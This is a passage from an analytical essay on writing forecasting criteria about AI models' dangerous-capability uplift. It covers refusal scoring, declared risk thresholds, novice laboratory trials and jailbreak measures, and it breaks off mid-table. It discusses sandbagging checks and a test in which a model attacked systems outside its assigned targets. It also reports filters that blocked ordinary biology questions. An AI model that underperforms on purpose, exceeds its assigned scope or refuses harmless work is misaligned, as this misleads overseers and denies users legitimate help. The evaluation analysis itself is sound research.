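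Helpful-only models can fail in less dramatic ways. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, which lowers scores directly. Most of the five models also went along with users who expressed delusions, which could matter in an uplift trial because a novice gains little from a model that endorses a mistaken plan. Anthropic saw similar behavior in Mythos 5.1, which offered optimistic plans and corrected them readily when challenged, so users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. Anthropic thought these faults might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version its experts used. If so, the public model with its safeguards defeated could help a novice more than the trial suggested.

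Developers can look for sandbagging in their own results. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts of its dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final and helpful-only ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. This check can only catch underperformance that leaves traces in what the model writes. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever revealing it in its reasoning, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that anyone should count on this continuing. A criterion can reasonably ask whether the developer ran such a check, but making it a condition for "no" would be a mistake, because a clean result can't rule out underperformance that leaves no trace.

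### Measured scores and declared thresholds

A developer can state that a model has reached a risk threshold without a particular test score, and vice versa, because the statement also depends on the developer's caution, the definitions in its policy and its view of its safeguards.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later in the document, it says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. It adds that certainty is difficult and that the results support the view that Mythos 5.1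 "may cross" the threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic again uses the word "treat".

A question that resolves on "Anthropic finds that the model has CB-1 capabilities" could therefore lead to a dispute over a single document. The question writer can prevent this by listing the acceptable wordings. "Determines that the model meets the threshold" is the strictest. "Treats the model as meeting it" also covers precautionary decisions, and "cannot rule it out" is looser still. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though its new models were High, which fits the second wording. Its later language on GPT-6.2 was firmer. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI "determined" that both new models meet Critical for cyber capability and High for biology and chemistry. The High designation stayed the same even though, he reports, the new models scored slightly lower than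 the previous model on the High-level biological tests.

In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Both can be true if CB-2 requires a model to replace a rare specialist, because a model can save a well-funded team a great deal of time without doing that. An earlier wording of the threshold covered models that could significantly help such attackers in general, but Anthropic later narrowed it in a policy revision. Under the earlier wording, the June finding would have looked much like a "yes". A question about CB-2 should quote the definition it relies on, so that a later revision can't change the answer.

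A model can also score in the danger range without its developer declaring that it has crossed the threshold. In the influence-campaign test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer distinguishes between strong models and uses simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the test, but a forecaster who treated the score range as the threshold would have expected the question to resolve "yes".

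Expert exercises leave even more to judgement. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without a published cut-off, forecasting the declaration largely means forecasting the company's judgement, and benchmark trends are only a rough guide to that.

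Sometimes a developer does not clearly declare whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic notes that when a model passes a threshold for which the company already has suitable safeguards, it may spend less time discussing whether the model passed. It also applied expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 while concluding that the model had not reached CB-2. A question should not count a brief discussion or a new safeguard as a declaration unless its criterion says so.

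Someone who wants to know about capability should use a score, with the version and effort stated. A declaration is better for someone who needs to know when a company will change its behaviour. The wet-lab trial with mid-2025 models showed that a novice's success in a real laboratory is a separate matter, and neither a benchmark score nor a declaration can stand in for it.

### When only the developer has the raw model

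The main weakness of raw-model criteria is that the evidence usually comes from the developer, which has the most to lose or gain from the answer. The developer chooses the snapshot, the tools and the publication date. It may have reason to play down a dangerous result that would delay a release, or to play up a cyber score that would attract security customers. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the model they can buy will refuse the question or pass it to another system.

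External evaluators reduce this problem. Anthropic says it gives them different versions, including some without harmlessness training. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. The UK institute also tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The institute reported that, in simulations, the model attacked systems outside its assigned targets several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

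The Astra result is useful evidence from a body that doesn't sell the model. Completing such an attack, even in a simulation, shows that the model has some of the necessary skills. But the test measured how often Astra went beyond its instructions, not how much it would help a person who asked for an attack. Other outside work on Astra addressed different questions, such as the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well observers can monitor its reasoning, which are included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

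Switching off the classifiers doesn't produce a raw model. Any remaining refusal training can still lower the score, as it did when SecureBio ran agent tasks on GPT-5.5. Outside results therefore often set a lower minimum for the model's capability than the developer's own results do, though they are more independent. The developer also limits outside testing by deciding who gets access, for how long and to which version.

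A developer may also leave its declaration unchanged despite outside evidence. Shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its automated research threshold partly because there had been no sustained doubling, and it did not declare the threshold crossed for 5.2. Mowshowitz objected, though he noted that METR's estimate concerned a more advanced internal model. This disagreement was about research speed rather than misuse, but a similar one could arise over a cyber or biological threshold, so question writers have to specify whose finding counts.

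For a score-based question, a judge can accept results from both the developer and approved outside evaluators, and use the highest one that meets the stated conditions. Each sound test shows the minimum a model can do, so a lower outside score doesn't refute a higher one from the developer. Outside results are most valuable when they are higher, because they show that the developer's test missed something. A declaration-based question should name one decision-maker, since two organisations can apply different definitions to the same evidence.

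A criterion for the ministry might read: "Resolves yes if, by 31 December 2027, a developer or the UK AI Security Institute publishes an average score of at least 0.80 on the named test, from at least five runs with web access, for any model version that refused fewer than 5% of the questions. The model need not be on sale." With the limit on refusals, the judge doesn't have to decide whether a version counts as "helpful-only". The limit also allows a test with classifiers off if refusal training barely affected the result, as with SecureBio's virology score for GPT-5.5. If a developer never publishes its refusal rate, the question could still lack usable evidence, so forecasters should lower their probability of a "yes".

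## Criteria that name the public product

Anyone with an account can test a public product, so a forecasting question about one can resolve without a score from the developer. But an outsider's score depends on both the model's ability and how often it refuses. The tester has to decide how to score the test questions the product refused to answer, and that decision alone can determine how the forecasting question resolves.

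### Scoring the refusals

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. The product refuses 40 and answers 60, and 45 of its answers (75%) are correct. A forecasting question asks whether the product will score at least 50%.

| How the tester treats the 40 refusals | Score | Resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 45 of 100, or 45% | No |
| Leaves them out | 45 of 60, or 75% | Yes |
| Credits them at chance, on a test with four options per question | 55 of 100, or 55% | Yes |
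| Accepts replies from an older model that takes over blocked requests and gets half of them right | 65 of 100, or 65% | Yes |

Suppose a product refuses a share r of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a. If refusals count as failures, its score is (1 − r) × a, which falls below a threshold T once r exceeds 1 − T/a. Here that limit is one third, so the product could refuse at most 33 questions and still pass.

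Leaving out refusals gives a good estimate of the model's ability only if the refused questions resemble the answered ones. They may not, because filters target the questions that look most dangerous, and those could also be the hardest. The model's accuracy on all 100 questions could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have missed every refused question, to 85%, if it would have got them all right. The method is also unreliable at high refusal rates. A product that answers only three of 100 questions and gets all three right scores 100%, so a criterion that leaves out refusals should also require the product to answer a minimum share of the questions.

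When a question is about what customers get, it is natural to count refusals as failures, because a refusal gives the customer nothing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* when they ran four models without human users on long virology tasks, ten times each. The scores from those runs therefore reflect the help a user would have received, and may understate the models' knowledge.

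The rule is harder to apply when a product passes blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, uses more than one rule for scoring blocked tasks in a single table of results. Fable 5.1 scored zero on blocked tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On the other benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cyber tasks and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on blocked tasks but Fable 5.1 did not, so part of the gap between Fable 5's 17.1% and Fable 5.1's 31.4% may come from the difference in scoring.

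Whether to count replies from a fallback model can also reverse the answer to a question about the Virology Capabilities Test. If Fable 5.1 passed every question to Opus 5 and those replies counted, it would score about 0.55, well above the expert average. If each transfer counted as a refusal instead, it would score zero. The 0.55 may be too high, because customers get Opus 5 with its own safeguards, which may have been off for the published score.

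Opus 5's replies should count if the question is about what an ordinary customer can get, but not if it is about how well Fable's filters work. Testers can usually report both scores because Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would tell users whenever another model answered.

A developer's average refusal rate can't replace a count of refusals on the benchmark itself. Fable 5's filters triggered in few sessions, but most customers never ask about hacking. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, the filters triggered consistently on every cyber capability evaluation. Anthropic concluded that the product's cyber performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. If a criterion depended on "Fable 5.1's published score" on a hacking benchmark, the judge would find no such score and would have to decide whether to accept Opus 4.8's instead.

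### Products at the extremes

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested products near both ends of the range in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmless and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

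Every scoring rule gives GLM-5.2 the same result, because it never refused. Opus 4.7's result depends on the rule. If refusals count as failures, its score is close to zero. If the tester excludes them, too few answers may remain to score, and a tester who gives up may publish nothing. A question asking which model would do better on the benchmark might therefore resolve for GLM-5.2, or not resolve at all, even though SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

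Refusal rates also depend on which questions a tester asks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) as an agent, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. This supports SaferAI's general finding, but blocking fewer questions is a weaker result than blocking none. A criterion that the product "refuses no biology request" could resolve yes on one organisation's questions and no on the other's, so the writer should name the question set and allow a small refusal rate, such as 5%.

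The product most willing to help was also not the most capable. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. A question about how much help the public can get should therefore set a threshold for the score as well as for refusals. The test should also run on the developer's own service, because Z.ai's safeguards on its hosted version don't apply to someone who downloads the weights.

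### What "publicly available" covers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Suppose a forecasting question were whether "a publicly available model" would reach 60%. One judge could resolve it no, because the version on general sale fell short. Another could resolve it yes, because Fable gives the public access to the same weights that passed 60% as Mythos.

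The difference is far greater for cyberattacks. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. With its safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 would probably score close to zero on the same test if the judge counted blocked requests as failures.

Restricted access also comes in several forms. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for vetted professionals and leaves the others in place. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens cyber safeguards, and in September it covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow. An approved biologist and an approved security company could therefore both use "Mythos 5.1" but have different requests refused, and the published cyber scores would not describe the biologist's version.

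Model names also don't always match access tiers. In June, Anthropic described its planned biology tier in one place as Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, and in another as access to Mythos 5. Every business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos.

OpenAI offers the separate GPT-6 Cyber and also has two levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests that a small group of testers can make. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at writing exploits. With Anthropic's models, a judge can look for the name Mythos, but a headline reporting that "Astra" had built a working exploit could refer to either level of access.

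A delayed release can also leave a model only partly available. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access first. If a question had closed during those two weeks, the judge would have needed to know whether partner access counted.

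Even the ordinary public product can differ between the developer's app and its API. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often its reply did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). It was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, with a near-final version of the site's prompt. The model therefore helped with the harm about 11 times as often through the API (5.33% against 0.47%).

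The comparison with Opus 5 also reversed. Opus 5 was the safer model through the API, at 96.34%, but the less safe one on claude.ai, at 98.54%. Anthropic ran these tests without its production filters and graded them strictly, so customers would probably get harmful help less often than these figures suggest. Still, a question about which product refuses more reliably could have opposite answers for the API and claude.ai.

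A writer can prevent most of these disputes by defining "publicly available" as "a version that any adult can use within a day of signing up, on standard terms and without vetting", and then naming the app or API. That definition includes Fable 5.1 and excludes Mythos 5.1 and partner previews. Business products such as Claude Security need a separate sentence in the criteria, because some customers can get them easily and others can't get them at all.

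### Results that hold for a date

Fable 5 changed several times in its first two months on sale. At its launch in June, most biology requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, it loosened the biology filter, which mostly affected everyday health and educational questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked but now went to Opus 5.

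A virology test would therefore probably have triggered the filter in both June and mid-August, but a different Opus model would have replied each time. The score could have changed even though Fable's weights and its treatment of virology had not. The 85% cut in biology blocks would have been a poor guide to how often the test was blocked, because that figure covers all biology requests from customers, and a virology benchmark contains almost no requests of the kind Anthropic unblocked.

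A looser filter alone can raise the score a lot. If a product stays 75% accurate on the questions it answers while its refusal rate falls from 40% to 20%, its score, counting refusals as failures, rises from 45% to 60%. A forecaster watching the score could also miss a large gain in what the model can do. If accuracy rises from 75% to 90% while refusals rise from 40% to 50%, the score stays at 45%.

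A forecast about the public product therefore needs one estimate for the model and another for the company's filter policy. Anthropic's recent record suggests that it loosens its filters as it learns to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. With Fable 5.1, it expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters per session. It also began letting the public version look for flaws in source code, though not write exploits for them. But a few months of changes at one company are weak evidence for a forecast that runs to the end of 2027, and a serious incident could reverse the trend.

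Developers can also tighten a product, for example by patching a jailbreak. Some changes apply only to certain users. On 1 September Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation in one particular way, to make it harder for competitors to copy the model's abilities. Existing accounts kept the feature for the time being, so two testers could have used slightly different products on the same day.

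Long studies can run into this problem even when they don't depend on one product. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for a study by Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the models participants could use. Only 11% of participants used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results. Such a change would be harder to accommodate in a test of a single product.

A criterion should refer to the date of the test, not the date of publication, because a paper published in December may describe a product that customers last used in July. The writer also has to choose between "at any time during the quarter" and "on the closing date". The first wording counts a brief lapse in the filters and gives testers more chances to find a "yes", while the second describes the product at one moment. With either wording, the question should specify what happens if the developer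 has suspended the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### When the public product is the right choice

The best reason to name the public product is that outsiders can repeat the test. A developer can't settle the question by withholding a score, and if two groups disagree, a third can run the benchmark again. Outsiders can no longer repeat the test once the developer changes the filters, so testers should save the full replies and record the date, how they accessed the model and the number of refusals. A judge can then recalculate the score under the question's rule, even if the testers used a different one.

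The public product is also the version most people use, including the novices who use safeguarded models in uplift trials. A "yes" is strong evidence about how much help these people can get. If a product passes a dangerous-capability test with all its safeguards on and refusals counted as failures, ordinary customers can already get that level of help by asking.

A "no" answer is much weaker evidence if nobody tried to get past the filters. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on cyber tests in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the filters prevented any progress. Anthropic noted that the tests involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, so the result is a good guide only to what users who don't try to evade them could do.

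A developer can also lower the score with a filter that does little to stop attackers. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had not yet built a more precise filter. That was a defensible way to release the model quickly, but most of the blocked requests came from people with ordinary questions. If a forecasting question is meant to track protection against misuse, its writer can ask testers to also report how often the product refuses harmless questions, such as a student's question about cell division. A low score on the dangerous benchmark is weaker evidence of protection if the product refuses those too.

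## Trials with novices, with safeguards on and off

Benchmark scores measure what a model can answer, but uplift depends on what people manage to do with the answers. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the research nonprofit Active Site, compares the problem to driving, where someone can memorise the manual and still be a poor driver.

Two teams tested novices in 2025 and published their results in February 2026. Active Site put its novices in a laboratory and gave half of them models with no classifiers running. The data company Scale AI and SecureBio set computer-based tasks and left the models' safeguards on. The novices with safeguarded models improved a great deal, while the laboratory novices with models showed no significant gain. If safeguards were the main difference between the studies, the laboratory novices should have gained more.

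### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and any AI model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group.

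Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and could not replicate on its own. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

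Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%), where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

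Even within one trial, the answer can depend on who is counted. Among everyone assigned to a group, the gap in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 79.7% against 62.5%, which was significant (P = 0.025). A question about "a statistically significant gain on any laboratory task" therefore has to specify whether dropouts count as failures.

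### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. Far fewer people succeeded, so the power was much lower. At the internet group's actual success rate, they estimate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

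Doubling the odds here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them means a rise to about 17%. If AI access had nearly doubled the novices' success rate, a trial of this size would have missed it almost two-thirds of the time. By the team's own planning method, a trial would need about 440 people per group to have 90% power to detect the rise to 12%. The ratio is also unstable because there were so few successes, and three more in the AI group would have moved it from 0.79 to 1.38.

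Because the main result was so uninformative, the team later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. In that model, AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A gain of more than about 2.6 times is therefore unlikely, but a modest gain or no gain is quite possible. The estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because the team chose the analysis after seeing the main result. It also applies to single tasks, and an attacker would have to complete them all.

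"No significant uplift" is therefore a weaker finding than "no uplift". If a question resolves on statistical significance, its answer depends partly on how many people the researchers recruit. The question writer can reduce that dependence by requiring a minimum number of successes in the internet group, say 20, before any result counts.

### Which version the laboratory novices had

Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". In a Forecasting Research Institute post, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe some relevant models as "having their biosecurity safeguards removed". Neither phrase establishes that refusal training was gone, since a developer can switch off the classifiers and leave that training in place.

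Anthropic trained even its earlier models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, so researchers could get the same access without anyone making a helpful-only model for them.

The novices most likely used models with classifiers off and refusal training kept, but the three developers may not all have done the same thing. Some of the older models may never have had classifiers, in which case "not enabled" would describe the ordinary product. A forecasting question that accepts only results from "a helpful-only model" should not count this trial, and one that accepts "a model without safeguards" could lead to a dispute over whether the trial counts. Researchers running the next trial could prevent such disputes by listing which safeguards were on for each model and how often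 the model refused.

Refusals probably had little effect on this result, because the tasks were harmless. Hong and colleagues offer two other explanations for why models that beat experts on benchmarks helped novices so little. Benchmarks may leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, and the novices may not have known how to use the models well. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

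Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses the second explanation in an article published by METR (2026). He points out that a trial like this measures a model's maximum ability together with the participants' skill in using it. The same participants might have done no better with a helpful-only model. But someone asking about a dangerous pathogen would meet refusals far more often, so the trial is a poor guide to how much safeguards hinder an attacker.

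### Computer tasks with safeguards on

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background worked through many questions over two months, alternating between AI models and the internet alone. The other 47 could program and typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

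After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Applied to a baseline of 5%, it gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times as high. The interval around the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy between about 12% and 27%. A question asking whether AI makes novices "at least four times as accurate" would resolve yes if judged by the 4.16× figure and no if judged by the accuracies.

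On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts averaged about 22%. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. AI gave no significant advantage on the longest virology task (53.4% against 58.2%). Both groups had the key scientific paper for that task, which left less for a model to find.

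The safeguards on these models could trigger, since two of the four models that the team ran without human users refused most or all of the prompts on the longest task. But participants could choose among models from several companies, so anyone who was refused could ask a different model. The result therefore describes the help available from a group of products, in which the most permissive one matters most, and can't settle a question about a single product's safeguards.

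### What the 89.6% figure counts

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Later they say, more carefully, that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. The 89.6% is everyone except the 10.4% whose written notes, as classified by a language model, mentioned struggling with refusals or filters.

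Participants wrote the notes after each task, answering prompts about where they had got stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating. None of the prompts asked about safeguards. Someone who met two refusals, switched models and thought no more about it would count towards the 89.6%, as would someone whose questions never triggered a safeguard.

Eight out of 77 is 10.4%, and the team's other percentages for the AI group also fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part. The team probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each set of tasks. The coding also looks noisy, because the language model marked "LLM refusal" in the notes of 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the control group, who were working without AI.

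A bypass rate is the share of blocked users who get the information anyway. If 100 people use a product, 20 are refused, and 15 of those get past the refusal, the bypass rate is 75%. The share who mention no difficulty could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of the 20 mention the refusal. A judge therefore shouldn't use the 89.6% figure to resolve a question about how often people defeat safeguards.

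The accuracy scores are better evidence about the safeguards than the notes are. Novices gained a lot while the safeguards were on, so the safeguards did not prevent uplift on these tasks. They may still have reduced it, but nobody in the study used the same models without safeguards, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

### Why subtracting the results doesn't work

Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much safeguards change the help that novices get, because the studies differed in almost everything else too. In the laboratory, with classifiers off, AI access changed the success rate by −1.4 percentage points. On the computer tasks, with safeguards on, it changed accuracy by about +12 points. Subtracting one from the other would mean that safeguards add more than 13 points to that help, which makes no sense.

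| | Active Site | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding problems |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, from varied backgrounds |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Measure | Share of people who completed three tasks | Accuracy on the tasks |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off, refusal training unclear | On |
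| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The results without AI are similar only by coincidence, since one is a share of people and the other is an average accuracy. If the laboratory team had found the larger gain, subtracting one gain from the other would have looked more plausible but been just as wrong, because the tasks, the participants or the mix of models could have produced the difference.

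### A trial with three groups

To isolate the effect of safeguards, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to the internet alone, a public product or the raw version of the same model, and give all three groups the same tasks. Call the success rates I, P and R. The raw model's uplift is R − I, the product's uplift is P − I, and the effect of the safeguards is R − P. The share of the raw uplift that the safeguards remove is

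1 − (P − I) / (R − I).

If 10% of people succeed with the internet, 20% with the product and 40% with the raw model, the safeguards remove two thirds of the uplift. Researchers who tested only the product against the internet would see success double but would not learn whether the safeguards had helped. The share removed is meaningless when the raw model's uplift, R − I, is close to zero, as it may have been in the laboratory trial.

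One trial could serve several of the people who might ask about uplift. The ministry that wants early warning needs R − I, and the insurer needs R − P. The police unit needs P − I, provided the product is the most capable version criminals can access.

The hardest part is choosing the tasks. If they are as harmless as the ones in the laboratory trial, a precise filter will rarely trigger, P will be close to R, and the safeguards will look useless. A crude filter would trigger often, as Fable 5's would have done at launch, but the trial would then measure how much the product hinders ordinary students. Truly dangerous tasks would be unacceptable. Computer-based problems on sensitive subjects are a workable compromise, since Zhang and colleagues used some that provoked refusals. The researchers could check beforehand that the product blocks some of the requests a participant is likely to make.

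The product group should have that product and no other AI model, or people will switch when it refuses. Software should log every refusal, so that nobody has to infer them from notes, and the researchers should record the dates because developers change their filters. The researchers also have to decide whether participants may try to get round a refusal. If they may not, P describes people who accept refusals, and it will understate what a determined attacker could get.

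In the example, distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one with 90% power would take about 220 people per group, or 660 in all, more than four times as many as in the laboratory trial. Distinguishing 20% from 40% would take only about 90 per group. Scoring partial progress would help, because it provides more data to compare than a handful of complete successes. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Having each participant work under all three conditions in turn would also reduce the number of people needed, but novices would carry what they learned from the raw model into later tasks.

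Righetti, writing for METR, puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million. He notes that most of the cost is fixed, and that giving participants another AI model is "straightforward" once the researchers have recruited them. A separate group would cost more because it needs more people. He sees skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. A raw-model group would also require a developer willing to let novices use a version that answers nearly everything.

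### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the laboratory results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Most overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated the AI.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
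| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| The trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' medians came closest to both success rates, virologists' were furthest off, and biosecurity experts' fell in between. But the ratio between the virologists' two medians was closest to the actual ratio, because they expected novices to do fairly well with or without AI. So which group forecast best depends on whether the question was about the AI group's success rate or about uplift. The groups were small, and a ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what each person believed.

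Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. One question was about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The post gives the first-survey median for all 77 as 0.3% in the text and 0.2% in a footnote, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. A small change seems about right given the trial's low statistical power.

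Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, since an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill.

Their actual forecast for a 2026 repeat was much lower, with a median success rate of 7% for the AI group, rising to 11% by 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That narrow range shows that the forecasters agreed, but it is a poor guide to how much the result might vary, since in a group of 77 only exactly five successes would fall inside it.

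The survey described the repeat as using updated models but did not mention their safeguards. That omission matters more for 2026 models than for mid-2025 models because developers now block far more biology in some public products. A repeat with Fable 5 as first released to the public could have produced very different results from one with its classifiers off.

### Waiting for a trial with 2026 models

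No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices access to models from 2026. Active Site has said it will repeat its study. In an article for METR, Righetti calls for trials of this kind about every six months, to check whether the benchmarks developers run on each new model are still informative.

Until then, the internet group's result is the most reusable part of the 2025 trial, because it does not depend on any model or its safeguards. A forecaster can use the group's 6.6% success rate as the starting point for a repeat with the same tasks, but that rate is based on only five successes, and its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%.

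Forecasters also have to allow for delay. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. At that pace, a trial would have to finish by about the end of June 2027 to be published before a question closes on 31 December 2027. Much of the probability of a "no" should come from the chance that nobody publishes a trial in time.

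## Counting jailbreaks in the criterion

Until someone publishes a laboratory trial with 2026 models, most of the evidence about attackers who defeat a product's safeguards will come from red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They mainly report four measures: the share of harmful requests that get through, the share of whole tasks an attacker can finish, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and the time a misuser has before the developer cuts off the account. A product can look secure on one measure and exposed on another, so if the criterion is only that someone "can jailbreak" the model, the judge has to choose which measure to use.

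### Success per request

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol therefore failed to refuse 41%, nearly five times Astra's 8.5%.

But an attacker can try more than once. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success rises quickly, as it does with repeated attempts at a benchmark question.

| Chance per try | After 5 tries | After 20 tries |
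|---|---|---|
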